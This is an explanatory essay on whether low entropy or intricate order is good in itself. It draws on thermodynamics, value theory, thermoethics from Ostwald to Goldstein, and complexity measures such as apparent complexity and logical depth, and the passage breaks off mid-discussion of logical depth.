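# Do low entropy or intricate order make a state of the world good in itself, and can physics alone specify a goal?

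## What do entropy, order and intrinsic value mean here?

Some writers hold that a state of the world can be good because of the way its matter is arranged, whether or not anyone benefits. A crystal, a living cell and a performance of a symphony are all arrangements of matter that random shuffling would almost never produce, and most people think such things make the world better. On this view, their improbability or their organisation may be what makes them good.

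We need to define some terms before judging whether low entropy or intricate order is good in itself, because "improbable" has a narrower meaning in physics than in conversation, and "good" has more than one meaning in ethics. The claim is appealing because improbability and organisation look like things a physicist could measure, and a measurable good would settle many arguments.

### Entropy, with a hundred coins

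The concept of entropy grew out of the study of steam engines. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot found the largest fraction of heat that an engine could turn into work, and in 1865 the German physicist Rudolf Clausius coined the word "entropy" for the share of energy that no engine can use. In *What Is Entropy?*, Savitsky (2024) traces the idea from there to the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who redefined it in terms of probabilities.

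Boltzmann's version of entropy distinguishes a microstate, which is a complete specification of every particle, from a macrostate, which is the set of microstates that share the same large-scale description. In a row of 100 coins, for example, the exact sequence of heads and tails is the microstate, and the number of heads gives the macrostate. There are 2^100 possible sequences, or about 1.27 × 10^30. Exactly one is all heads, 100 have a single tail, and, according to UCF Pressbooks' *Thermodynamics*, about 10^29 have exactly fifty heads. On average, someone who tossed the whole row once a second would see exactly fifty heads every twelve or thirteen tosses, but would wait about three trillion times the present age of the universe to see all heads.

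Every individual sequence is equally probable, though. All heads has one chance in 1.27 × 10^30, and so does any particular jumble. Macrostates differ in probability because some contain vastly more sequences than others. A physicist who calls a crystal improbable is describing its macrostate.

Entropy turns the count into a quantity:

S = k ln W

Here W is the number of microstates in the macrostate, ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The formula is on Boltzmann's tombstone, although he never wrote it down, as Uffink notes in *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics*. For all heads, W is 1, so ln W and the entropy are both zero. For fifty heads, ln W is about 67, so the entropy is about 67k. The logarithm makes entropies add. Two rows of coins with W arrangements each have W × W joint arrangements, and the logarithm of that product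 is ln W + ln W.

The second law of thermodynamics, that the entropy of an isolated system does not fall, then becomes a statement about odds. If a row of a hundred coins starts as all heads and you keep flipping coins at random, the row will drift towards fifty heads and nearly always stay close to that number. This happens only because about 96 per cent of all possible sequences have between forty and sixty heads. A glass of water has about 10^25 molecules, so the chance of its entropy falling noticeably while it is isolated is negligible.

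Order can still increase in one place. Water that freezes into a crystal loses entropy, but it gives off heat, and the heat raises the entropy of the surroundings by more. Savitsky recounts that the physicist Carlo Rovelli, as a student, thought he had found an exception to the second law when he shook oil and water in a jar and watched them separate. He could not see that separating made the liquids' molecules move faster, which left the liquids more disordered overall.

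Coarse-graining is the choice of which fine details to ignore when grouping microstates into macrostates. Grouping the rows of coins by their number of heads was one such choice, and it matters for the ethics. Someone could instead group the rows by whether they match, coin for coin, a jumble she wrote down yesterday. Her jumble would then have a macrostate to itself and an entropy of zero, while the all-heads row would share a macrostate with every other row.

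Physicists usually group states by what instruments can register or control, such as temperature and pressure, but the physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that some choice always remains. In his example, as Savitsky describes it, two kinds of argon are identical except that one dissolves in "whifnium", an element nobody has discovered yet. If the divider between them is removed, then as far as anyone can tell, nothing happens and the entropy stays the same. After whifnium is discovered, a scientist can tell the gases apart, will calculate that the entropy rises as they mix, and can build a piston that gets useful work out of the mixing.

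Savitsky concludes that entropy measures an observer's ignorance. The example fits a weaker reading about as well, in which entropy is a plain fact once someone fixes the grouping but has no single value until then. Even on the weaker reading, anyone who holds that low entropy is good has to say which grouping counts, without simply picking the one that gives low entropy to the things they already like.

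The whifnium piston also illustrates free energy, which is energy in a form that can still do work. An engine placed between a tank of hot water and a tank of cold water can run on the heat flowing between them. Mixing the two tanks leaves the total energy unchanged, but the engine stops because the entropy has risen and the free energy is gone. For a system held at a fixed temperature T, with total energy U and entropy S, one common definition of free energy is F = U − TS. Every living thing runs on free energy, taking in energy as food or sunlight and giving it off as heat.

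### Good for its own sake

Intrinsic value is the value a thing has for its own sake, apart from what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* illustrates the idea by asking why it is good to help people in need. It is good because their needs are satisfied, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. At some point the answer has to be that something just is good, and that thing has intrinsic value. Instrumental value is the value a thing has because it helps to bring about something else of value. Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, gives the example of money, which would not be worth having if it couldn't get anyone anything else.

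Everyone in this debate accepts that low entropy has instrumental value, because without free energy there would be no life or music. They disagree about whether low entropy is also intrinsically valuable.

Heathwood also distinguishes what is good for someone from what is simply a good state of affairs. A cure is good for the patient, but "It's a good thing that the forest didn't burn down" need not be about anybody's benefit. The claim that low entropy or order is good in itself requires the second, impersonal kind of goodness, which not everyone accepts. Heathwood lists Thomas Hobbes and, among recent philosophers, Judith Thomson and Richard Kraut as holding that all goodness is goodness for someone, or a view close to that. If they are right, a lifeless crystal could be good only if it benefited something, and the claim fails regardless of the physics. Most of the argument about order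 is among people who accept impersonal goodness, at least provisionally.

Which things are good is a separate question from what makes them good. Many people would agree that a living cell is a good thing to have in the universe, but they might think so because it is alive, or beautiful, or developing into a person. The entropy theorist has to show that the cell is good because its arrangement is improbable, which is much harder than showing that it is good.

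The whifnium example also slightly complicates the meaning of "intrinsic". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who reserves "intrinsic" for the value a thing has in virtue of its non-relational properties and uses "final" for value as an end. If entropy depends on what some observer can tell apart, it is a relational property, and low entropy could have final value at most. The encyclopedia keeps the older usage, in which "intrinsic" means "for its own sake", and in that sense low entropy could still have intrinsic value.

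A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Someone who likes heads could score each row of coins by its number of heads. Someone who likes low entropy could score it by minus its entropy, which puts all heads and all tails in joint first place. The function describes what the agent prefers, but not whether those preferences are right or how hard the agent pushes towards the outcomes it prefers (its optimisation pressure).

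### Three different claims

Writers on this subject tend to blur three claims: that low entropy is good, that intricate structure is good, and that the process physics favours is good. The coins show that the first two differ. A row of all heads has the lowest possible entropy but no intricate structure. If the coins instead spell a twelve-letter word in standard computer code, with heads for one, tails for zero and four coins to spare, the row will have roughly as many heads as tails. That puts it in or near the macrostate with the highest entropy, so counting heads can't distinguish the word from noise. Capturing the structure that the word has and noise lacks requires a measure of complexity, and there are several rival ones.

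The same is true of real matter. A flawless crystal near absolute zero has much less entropy than the same mass of living tissue, yet anyone who admires the tissue for its organisation will find the crystal duller. So the admiration for cells and symphonies that started this line of thought supports the claim about structure far better than the claim about entropy.

The claims about process, low entropy and structure can conflict, so an argument for one may well be an argument against another. The second law describes a drift towards higher entropy, and Savitsky infers that any structure that arises, whether a star or an animal, in the end only adds to the dissipation of energy. Someone who thinks the good lies wherever physical change is heading should therefore welcome the dissipation, while someone who thinks low entropy is good should regret it. Someone who values structure could do either,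 since building a cell lowers entropy inside the cell but raises it overall.

### Two tests

The British moral philosopher W. D. Ross used a thought experiment, quoted by Heathwood, to argue that pleasure is not the only good. It compares two states of the universe with equal amounts of pleasure, one in which everyone is thoroughly virtuous and one in which everyone is vicious. Anyone who thinks the first is better has given up the view that only pleasure counts. In a matched comparison like this one, the two worlds are equal in one measured quantity and differ in other respects.

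It works just as well for entropy. Imagine two worlds with the same entropy, one full of people enjoying their lives and the other full of people in agony. Any small difference in entropy could be removed by adding warm gas to an empty region of the lower-entropy world. Hardly anyone would call these worlds equally good, and anyone who prefers the happy one accepts that value depends on more than low entropy.

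That is all it shows, however. Suppose, as a simplification, that the value of a world is

V = aN + bH

where N is the amount of order in it, H is the amount of happiness, and a and b are the weights each deserves. In two worlds with the same N, the difference in value is b times the difference in happiness. The weight a has dropped out of the sum, so the comparison gives no information about whether a is large, small or zero. A monist, who thinks order the only good, has to set b at zero, and the comparison refutes that. A pluralist, for whom order is one good among several, loses nothing.

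Monists object that a pluralist's list of goods looks arbitrary. If there is a reason for including these goods and no others, then whatever qualifies a thing for the list seems to be the one real good. Heathwood thinks the objection has some force but notes that it can be turned against monists, who may be no better able to explain why there should be just this one good.

Testing whether order is good in itself means varying only the order and holding everything else equal. This is hard with entropy, because changing the entropy of an inhabited world will probably also change something about its inhabitants' lives. A fair comparison needs a difference that affects nobody, such as a lump of matter beyond anyone's reach that is crystal in one world and vapour in the other.

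The other route is the isolation test, in which we imagine that a thing exists alone and ask whether its existence would still be good. G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher who made the test famous and used it on beauty, describes it in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903; Standard Ebooks edition). He thought it guarded against two mistakes, and an entropy theorist risks making both.

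One mistake is to suppose that whatever we cannot do without must be good in itself. People could easily make this mistake about low entropy, which is about as indispensable as anything could be. Heathwood mentions that monists about pleasure or desire explain away other people's intuitions in a similar way, by saying that we get so used to a reliable means that we start to treat it as an end. He warns that explanations of this kind, pushed far enough, would discredit every intuition about value, including the monists' own.

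The other mistake is to find a property that all valuable things share and conclude that they are valuable only because of it. Moore rejects this inference because of his principle of organic unities, that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Friendships, cells and symphonies may well all depend on low entropy, but that would not show that low entropy is what makes them valuable.

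Moore's principle also limits what we can conclude from his own test. He thought that the emotion in someone's enjoyment of a beautiful thing might have little or no value by itself and yet add a great deal to the value of the whole experience. Similarly, even if a solitary crystal were worth nothing, a defender could still hold that order improves the wholes it belongs to. The formula above would then be wrong, because the contributions wouldn't simply add. But the defender would have given up the original claim that order is good by itself.

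Isolating a property is also odd, because low entropy is always the entropy of something. Roderick Chisholm, an American philosopher, tried to build a definition of intrinsic value from Moore's test, but changed his approach after objections to the details. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first asked what value there would be if a state were the only valuable one in existence. He later asked what attitude would be fitting towards that state, considered without its circumstances or consequences. The later version requires less imagination, but like Moore's it relies on judgement rather than measurement, and people disagree about the value of a crystal that exists alone.

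### From "is" to "ought"

*Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), gives the classic reason to doubt that physics alone could establish what is good. Hume observes that writers on morality begin with statements about what is and then suddenly switch to statements about what ought to be. He asks them to justify the switch, because it "seems altogether inconceivable" that the second kind of statement could be deduced from the first. Later philosophers sharpened this into the rule that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises only about what is. The rule also applies to conclusions about what is good. The fact that entropy rises therefore doesn't imply that we should speed up the rise, slow it down or ignore it.

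Another of Hume's arguments in the same section is probably less damaging than it sounds. A sapling that outgrows and kills its parent tree stands in the same relation to it as a murderous child does to a parent, yet nobody thinks the sapling wicked. Hume concludes that wickedness cannot consist in relations of that sort. His argument concerns moral merit, whereas the claim about a crystal is that its existence is good, and Heathwood distinguishes the goodness of states of affairs from the moral merit of people and deeds. Hume's point about "is" and "ought" applies to claims about goodness as well.

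If Moore was right, defining "good" as "low in entropy" wouldn't settle whether low entropy is good. He argued that, for any definition of this kind, it still makes sense to ask whether a thing with the property is good, which it wouldn't if the two meant the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records considerable disagreement over whether this argument succeeds.

A theorist can still state a value premise openly. "Intricate order is good in itself" is not a finding of physics, but a valid argument can combine it with findings that are. Moore treated his own starting points in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he held that people recognise truths about intrinsic goodness as self-evident and do not infer them from non-moral facts, and he thought that trying to prove such truths from other propositions was a sign of confusion.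 A less confident theorist can defend the premise by checking what it implies about particular cases and whether it still looks plausible once the instrumental benefits of order are set aside.

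## Does being thermodynamically improbable make a state valuable?

A potter may need months to make a vase that a football can smash in an instant. Savitsky uses a similar example to show how fragile order is. The second law of thermodynamics explains why the vase is easier to destroy than to make. Only a minute share of the ways to arrange the clay amount to a vase, so almost any large random change will ruin it. The same is true of eyes, cities and manuscripts. Because so few arrangements of matter are like these things, their rarity can seem to be what makes them good.

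Entropy is appealing as a standard of value because it is measurable and because the second law holds everywhere, so the standard would apply to beings of any species or culture. People have been building ethical theories on this basis for over a century, although they do not all claim the same kind of value for low entropy.

### From Ostwald to Goldstein

The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald wanted to replace Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that you should act only on principles that could serve as a general law. His replacement, the "energetic imperative", was "Don't waste energy, use it", and he used the name as the title of a 1912 essay collection. Free energy can't be recovered once it has dissipated, and Ostwald thought that all cultural activity was an effort to capture some of it for human purposes first. He even derived fairness from this, arguing that unfair treatment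 provokes resistance, which wastes energy.

According to Čapek (1967), in *Ostwald, Wilhelm (1853–1932)*, Ostwald held that the concept of value would be meaningless in a world where time could run backwards. On this view, the second law is a condition for there being any values, but low entropy need not be one of them. Ostwald's imperative to save energy is about instrumental value, since the reason to save energy is to use it.

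The sociologist Max Weber had already attacked this way of thinking in *"Energetic" Theories of Culture* (1909), his review of an earlier book by Ostwald. According to Weber, Ostwald measured progress largely by the ratio of usable energy obtained to raw energy spent. A petroleum lamp scored 2 per cent and a gas lamp with an incandescent mantle 10 per cent. Weber objected that, applied to art, this ratio would rank the fastest painter highest. He added that an artistically perfect table takes a great deal of energy to make but holds no more calories than a lump of wood of the same size.

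Ostwald also accepted that energy conversion would be most efficient if it were infinitely slow, so people always give up some efficiency for speed. How much they should give up depends on what they want the energy for, so the ratio can't determine it. The imperative was also flexible in practice. Čapek records that Ostwald opposed war before 1914 because it wasted energy, then defended German nationalism during the First World War because the German state was so efficient.

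In *Xenology*, a treatise on extraterrestrial life, Freitas (1979) made the much bolder claim that all living beings should act "so as to minimize the total entropy of the universe", or equivalently to maximise its "negentropy" (negative entropy, or order). He wanted ethical rules that would bind any two civilisations that met. Ernst Fasan had earlier derived such rules from Kant, but Freitas objected that Kant sorts beings into rational and non-rational and leaves no room for minds as far above ours as ours are above a termite mound, so he started from thermodynamics instead.

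Freitas called this approach thermoethics. It gives more rights, and deeper responsibilities, to beings with more negentropy. It also yields three duties in strict order of priority: avoid destroying order, preserve it, and create it. From these he derived more specific rules. A race may defend itself if the defence destroys less order than it saves, and may even commit suicide if the universe gains more order than the race loses. Freitas is claiming that order has intrinsic value, since nobody has to benefit from it. Effective accelerationism, a recent technology movement, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same physics and favours dissipation.

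*Negentropism* (Cooper 2022), a doctoral thesis at Murdoch University, applies the idea to ecology and economics. Living things work against the universe's tendency towards disorder, and Cooper holds that this gives moral value an objective foundation. He proposes negentropy as a measure of the value in living things and whatever they make, including the products of human labour. His phrase "fundamental locus of value" suggests intrinsic value, although he also wants the measure to guide economic decisions.

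The most recent version comes from the philosopher and novelist Rebecca Newberger Goldstein, whose book *The Mattering Instinct* appeared in January 2026. She argues that people long to prove to themselves that their lives deserve the attention they give them, and that some ways of doing so are better than others. In *How Our Deepest Human Longing Drives and Divides Us*, her summary of the book, she says that life, love, knowledge, peace and everything else worth living for are highly ordered states, which are hard to achieve because of the second law of thermodynamics, and that a good life joins in the struggle to achieve them.

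Goldstein does not claim to derive this from physics. Horgan (2026), in *The Upside and Downside of Our Longing to Matter*, quotes her as saying that "You can't deduce an ought from an is" but that the second law "captures our moral intuitions". On that reading, love, knowledge and the rest are valuable in themselves, while low entropy is only something they need and a sign that they are present.

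Low entropy is not a very reliable sign that a state is valuable. A prison camp can be extremely orderly, and a rich city at peace burns far more fuel, and so produces more entropy, than a starving city under siege. Horgan reports a claim that tyrants such as Trump and Putin are increasing entropy on a historic scale, but this is hard to take literally.

The physicist Nicole Yunger Halpern replied to the book in *How I learned to stop worrying and…no, I've always adored entropy* (Quantum Frontiers, April 2026). She agrees that bodies must keep their own entropy low to survive, but adds that they do this by producing even more entropy around them. Someone working at a desalination plant lowers the entropy of the water by separating out the salt. She gets the energy for this work from food, and her body heat raises the entropy of the surrounding air by more. Yunger Halpern concludes that living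 things are better described as entropy's partners than as its enemies. On this account, both low entropy and the production of entropy have instrumental value.

### Improbable under which description?

A heap of shards is also in one exact microstate, which is just as improbable as the vase's. This follows from the uniform measure, which gives equal probability to every microstate compatible with the same fixed conditions, such as total energy. The rule is easy to apply to coins, but particles have continuously varying positions and momenta, so physicists give equal probability to equal volumes in the space of all possible positions and momenta. They have good reason to do this, because as an isolated system evolves under the laws of mechanics, a region of that space changes shape but keeps its volume (Liouville's theorem), so a uniform distribution stays uniform.

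According to Savitsky, Jaynes offered a different justification, which is that someone with only partial information about a system should treat every configuration that fits the information as equally likely, because anything else would introduce a bias.

No exact arrangement is more improbable than any other. If improbability made exact states valuable, they would all be equally valuable, and smashing a vase would lose nothing. The claim therefore has to be about macrostates, so it depends on the coarse-graining, which is how exact states are grouped into macrostates.

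Physics narrows that choice more than the whifnium example may suggest. Once we say which quantities we can measure and control, such as temperature, pressure and chemical composition, the entropy change in a process is an empirical fact, and two laboratories working independently would agree about the entropy of ice. The entropy change also limits how much work anyone can get out of the process, so an engineer who ignores a difference that her equipment can exploit will get the limit wrong. Discovering whifnium would alter the entropy change we should calculate for argon, but only because it would give people a new way to extract work.

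The grouping that suits engineers is wrong for the moral argument, though. A page of a Beethoven quartet and a page with the same amount of ink in random blots have practically identical thermodynamic entropies at the same temperature. We could separate them by adding "readable as good music" to the description of the macrostate, which would put the quartet in a very small class. But we would have used our judgement of what is valuable to define that class, so its smallness could not be our reason for the judgement. Any narrow enough description picks out a rare state, including a precise description of the blots.

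Suppose the defender therefore accepts the physicist's grouping and takes the measured entropy at face value.

### Ice and a dead body

Freezing a kilogram of water at 273 K removes about 334 kJ of heat. The entropy of the water falls by the heat divided by the temperature:

ΔS = 334,000 J ÷ 273 K ≈ 1,220 J/K, or about 1.2 kJ/K

Since S = k ln W, dividing the entropy decrease by Boltzmann's constant k gives the drop in ln W, which is about 9 × 10^25. The number of microstates has fallen by a factor of about e^(9 × 10^25), a number with nearly 4 × 10^25 digits. The entropy decrease is about 2.65k per molecule, as if each molecule had lost thirteen out of every fourteen arrangements available to it.

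We can compare this with the kind of order people work to create. Yunger Halpern imagines thirty utensils scattered around a friend's kitchen. Suppose each could lie in any of a million places and only one arrangement counts as tidy. Putting them all away then lowers the entropy by 30k × ln(10^6), or about 414k, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Freezing 157 molecules of water lowers it by the same amount. Sorting ten thousand randomly ordered library books into catalogue order is equivalent to freezing about 31,000 molecules, which would make a speck of ice roughly ten nanometres across.

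If thermodynamic improbability makes a state good, a bucket of water freezing overnight has enormous moral importance, far more than a library does. A defender might correctly reply that freezing doesn't lower the entropy of the world as a whole. If the air outside is at −18 °C (255 K), it gains about 1.3 kJ/K from the heat the water releases, slightly more than the water loses. But tidying a kitchen and growing a child also raise total entropy, so a defender who dismisses the ice for this reason must dismiss them too.

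A person's body has almost the same entropy just after death as it had just before. Its temperature is the same, nearly all its molecules are where they were, and the chemical gradients that kept its cells working have only begun to run down. Yet most people would say that something of great value has been lost, and the difference in entropy is far too small to account for that loss.

Over the next few hours, a 70-kilogram body that cools from 37 °C to a room temperature of 20 °C loses about 14 kJ/K of entropy, more than eleven times as much as the freezing water did. Judged by the body's own entropy, this cooling is an improvement, which makes things worse for the theory.

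Freitas would object to judging the body by itself, because his rule concerns the total entropy of the universe and he explicitly prefers a cosmic standard to a local one. But the cosmic standard is even less favourable to life. No one can reduce the total, so the most anyone can do is slow its rise. A living person turns about 100 watts of power almost entirely into heat, which adds almost 30 kJ/K to the total every day. This stops at death, and although the body then decays, the complete decay of fifteen kilograms of fat and ten of protein releases only about as much energy as twelve weeks of living. Food that nobody eats will eventually rot too, so the death may only delay the increase in entropy, but the rule still gives no reason to want the person alive.

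Freitas clearly did not intend this, and his examples suggest that he had something other than entropy in mind. He compares a man with a tree that uses about the same power, and gives the man a much higher negentropic rank because the man can process data at least ten billion times faster. But a large tree stores far more free energy than a man, so a thermodynamic count would rank the tree higher.

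This shift is easy to make because "entropy" has a second meaning in information theory. Savitsky repeats a story that the mathematician John von Neumann urged Claude Shannon, the founder of that field, to call his measure of uncertainty "entropy", partly because nobody knows what entropy really is, so Shannon would always have the advantage in a debate. Freitas's ranking by mental capacity may well be defensible, but the second law doesn't support it.

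### The first moments of the universe

The universe had its lowest entropy at the beginning, when it contained nothing alive. Soon after the Big Bang, matter and radiation were hot and spread almost perfectly evenly. In a jar of gas, an even spread means high entropy, but over cosmic distances gravity makes it a low-entropy state. Matter that clumps together heats up and gives off radiation, which enormously increases the number of possible microstates. A smooth start was therefore extraordinarily improbable. Rough estimates for the observable universe put its entropy at around 10^88 k in that early period and above 10^103 k today, with most of the increase in black holes.

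If a universe were better the lower its entropy, its best moment would have been the first, and it would have been getting worse ever since, even as the first cell and the first song appeared. The early universe had instrumental value because it made these things possible, but that doesn't make its low entropy good in itself.

Keeping entropy from rising would not help either, because people need it to start low and then rise. Horgan calls heat death, the state of maximum entropy that the second law points to, the most boring state possible, because nothing can happen in it. A universe kept at its lowest entropy forever would be nearly as uneventful, since almost every event, including having a thought, raises the total.

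### Why low entropy seems good

Nearly everything people value uses up free energy, so they have reason not to want it wasted. That makes Ostwald's imperative good advice, and Goldstein is right that the worthwhile things she lists depend on free energy. We can explain the whole attraction of low entropy this way, without supposing that low entropy is valuable in itself.

Heathwood's warning applies here, since explanations of this type can be used to discredit any value. Someone could say that we think pleasure is good only because pleasant things tend to keep us alive. But we can test the instrumental explanation of low entropy. If low entropy matters as a means, people should care about it when they can use it and lose interest when they can't.

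People seem to value low entropy mostly when it is useful. If a kilogram of ice at 0 °C is put in a room at 20 °C, an ideal engine running between the room and the melting ice could deliver about 24 kJ of work, enough to power a ten-watt lamp for forty minutes. If everything around the ice is also at 0 °C, no engine can get work from it. The ice has the same entropy in both places, but an engineer would want the first block and ignore the second, and it's hard to find anyone who regrets the loss when a useless block melts. Similarly, a worker in a desalination plant lowers the water's entropy by the same amount whether a city drinks the water or it runs straight back into the sea, but her effort would seem worthwhile only if the city drinks it.

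Low entropy was useful to somebody in every case that made it look good. This removes the main reason to think that useless ice has intrinsic value, though it doesn't prove that the ice has none.

### Living order, or one good among several

Defenders can reply that they never meant to include ice. In an earlier thesis, *Locating value in nature*, Cooper says that the order he values allows for adaptation and flexibility rather than being rigid, and he locates value in the tendency of living systems to create it. On this version, only the low entropy that living things maintain counts. This excludes ice, the early universe, and the corpse, which has stopped maintaining anything.

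The reply gets these cases right but gives up the original claim. The living body and the corpse have almost the same entropy, so the difference has to be that the living body actively keeps its entropy low. We could then drop the word "entropy" and say that life is valuable, as many people already believed. The philosopher Freya Mathews takes a view of this kind. She finds the basic form of value in a self-maintaining system's interest in realising itself, and she assumes that things have value only in relation to some possible valuer. That assumption excludes the claim that a lifeless state could be good whether or not it mattered to anyone.

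The restricted version also needs further conditions. A tumour maintains its own low entropy as actively as a liver does. Cooper includes things that living beings make, so the ice in a freezer might count while identical ice on a pond would not. A defender can handle both cases by adding a condition about health or purpose, but then the added conditions, rather than low entropy, distinguish good from bad.

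The other reply is that low entropy is one good among several. A pluralist can agree that a living body is worth far more than a corpse, since life or happiness may account for the difference, and can say that the universe gained more from life than it lost in order. The examples of ice and dead bodies don't refute this view. But it gives up on a single physical standard for everything, because someone has to weigh entropy against the other goods, and thermodynamics doesn't specify how.

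The numbers are also a problem for the pluralist. Freezing a kilogram of water lowers entropy about 10^21 times as much as putting the ten thousand library books in order. If every joule per kelvin has the same weight, any weight large enough for entropy to make the tidy library noticeably better would also make a bucket of ice more important than anything people have ever done. With a weight small enough to avoid that result, entropy would add nothing noticeable to the value of libraries or living bodies.

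The pluralist could avoid this by saying that extra order adds less value as the total grows. But the universe already contains so much ice and rock that any further order would then add almost none. Low entropy may still be very slightly good in itself, and no measurement could rule that out, but that value would be too small to explain why anyone admires a cell or a symphony.

Some theorists respond by abandoning thermodynamics. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses "entropy" in a non-physical sense to mean the destruction or impoverishment of informational objects. In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye name Ostwald and Freitas among the sources of thermoethics and think the approach is underexplored, but they base their own theory on a computational measure called logical depth. They point out that producing an ingot of aluminium takes a lot of energy, even though the ingot is not particularly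 complex.

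## How can intricate order be measured?

Anyone who admires structure rather than low entropy needs a measure other than entropy. A diamond has very low entropy and a gas at equilibrium has very high entropy, but one sentence can describe either. In *Waiting for Carnot*, a review of complexity measures, Bawden and Robinson (2015) quote the physicists Seth Lloyd and Heinz Pagels, who said that any reasonable measure should be zero at both extremes but not for the polymers, brains and chickens in between.

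Intermediate entropy isn't enough to make something intricate either. A jar with a crystal in one half and gas in the other has intermediate entropy, but it is no more intricate than the crystal and the gas themselves. Lloyd's list of complexity measures had over forty entries by 2001, and researchers have since proposed others, such as integrated information, which concerns how far a system's parts work as a whole.

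### Milk in coffee

Milk just poured into coffee is easy to describe while it sits in a layer on top, and again once the whole cup is a uniform brown. In between, it may form tendrils that would take pages to describe. Entropy rises the whole time, so it can't be a measure of this intricacy, which peaks partway through.

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, tried to measure intricate order in a simulated cup of coffee and milk. They filled the top half of a square grid with milk particles and the bottom half with coffee particles, one per cell. At each step, their program picked a random pair of neighbouring cells with different contents and swapped the contents.

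They then estimated entropy by compressing the whole grid and measuring the file size. A compression program such as gzip exploits repetition, so it shrinks an orderly file a great deal and a random one hardly at all. To estimate complexity, they first blurred the picture by replacing each cell with the average of a small square around it, and rounded each average to "mostly coffee", "mixed" or "mostly milk". They call the compressed size of this coarse-grained picture "apparent complexity". Blurring turns a well-mixed region into a flat patch, so random speckle no longer adds to the file size, but a tendril wider than the square remains visible.

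The estimated entropy rose, and the apparent complexity rose and then fell, as they had predicted. But the apparent complexity also rose and fell in a control model, where milk particles wander independently and can share a cell, even though they could prove that it should not. In the control, the expected amount of milk at any point depends only on the height in the cup and the time. If the squares are large enough, the averages stay close to these expected values, so anyone who knows the width of the grid, n, and the number of steps, t, can calculate practically the whole blurred picture. Describing it takes only about log₂ n + log₂ t bits plus a constant, which is about 27 bits plus the constant for a grid 100 cells wide after a million steps.

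Rounding had produced the hump in the control. Where milk fades smoothly into coffee, one row of cells lies on the border between two shades, and tiny fluctuations tip each cell one way or the other, making a ragged line that gzip can't compress. The team switched to seven shades and moved stray cells by one shade to match the majority of their row. This flattened the hump in the control but not in the main model. They took this as evidence that particles produce real complexity when they get in each other's way.

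They were wrong about that. Within days Brent Werness, a probability theorist, found a serious error, which Aaronson explains in a blog post also titled *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*. A mathematical result from 2009 implies that apparent complexity never becomes large in the main model either, and the remaining hump probably came from border cells that the correction had missed. Aaronson still defends the measure and the general idea that complexity rises and falls, but he concludes that particles jostling at random are not enough to produce this rise and fall. In a 2011 comment on Aaronson's post *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, Carroll had already written that milk in an undisturbed cup of coffee probably spreads evenly, and that he had poked his with a spoon to get the picture.

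The Ising model, a standard simplified model of a magnet, may be a better example. Its atoms all point the same way at very low temperatures and in random directions at high ones. At a critical temperature in between, they form patches of every size. Aaronson judged by eye that the apparent complexity at that temperature is almost certainly large, though he had no proof. Some patches would remain visible after a blur of almost any width, so the measured complexity should depend less than usual on the coarse-graining.

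In the coffee model, apparent complexity depends heavily on the coarse-graining. With no blurring, it equals the entropy estimate and never falls. With squares as wide as the cup, the picture is nearly uniform throughout, so apparent complexity barely rises. Aaronson and colleagues reply that their choice was not arbitrary, because particles interact with their neighbours and observers see large features more easily than small ones. This is a good reason to average over neighbouring cells, but it doesn't determine how large the squares should be.

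### Kolmogorov complexity and effective complexity

The sizes of the compressed files were a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a string of bits x. Long strings with a simple pattern have short programs, but most long strings don't, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself, and for a typical random string the shortest program is little more than a copy of the string.

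Kolmogorov complexity therefore behaves like entropy for a single string and is highest for noise. Bawden and Robinson point out that random letters score higher than any of Shakespeare's plays. According to *Organized Complexity* (2016), we can disregard the extra bits because a program that needs a random string would work just as well with any other random string.

Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed in 1996 that a measure of complexity should count only a thing's regularities. Their method splits the thing's description into a part that states its regularities and a part that fills in the random details, and the length of the first part is the effective complexity. In a weather station's temperature record, for example, the regularities would include the cycle of the seasons, and the day-to-day variation would be random detail. But a meteorologist who can trace some of that variation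 to passing storms will find more regularities in the same record and may give it a higher effective complexity.

Critics have objected that this makes the measure subjective. Gell-Mann and Lloyd answered by choosing the split whose two parts have the shortest total length, and breaking ties in favour of the shorter list of regularities. Bawden and Robinson accept that this is an objective way to choose between proposed splits, but note that someone still has to propose the splits and decide which regularities are interesting.

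A related measure, sophistication, makes the split mathematically precise. It represents the regularities by a set S of strings that includes x, such as "all strings with a 1 in every third place". Picking x out of S takes about log₂|S| further bits, where |S| is the number of strings in the set. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) for which

K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c

where c is a small allowance. This needs no blurring, but Aaronson and colleagues show that it has an awkward consequence. If a short program makes random choices as it runs, its output almost certainly has low sophistication, because "a typical output of this program" already states all the regularities. That covers the coffee cup with or without tendrils. It would seem to cover much of the universe too, if the universe began in a simple state and follows simple laws. They suggest limiting the time that the programs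 may take.

### Logical depth

In the 1980s, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed running time as a measure of complexity. The logical depth of a string is roughly the time its shortest program takes to produce it. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, justifies this definition by Occam's razor. The shortest program is the most economical explanation of how the string arose, so its running time is the number of steps in the string's most plausible history.

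Under the simple definition, a slight change to the computer can greatly change a string's depth. Suppose that the shortest program for a string is 5,000 bits long and runs for a year, while another is 5,001 bits long and finishes in a second. The string's depth is a year, but a slightly different computer could make the fast program the shorter one and reduce the depth to a second. Bennett therefore allowed for programs slightly longer than the shortest. In one of the versions quoted in *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), the depth of x at significance level s is the least time in which any program of length at most K(x) + s can output x.

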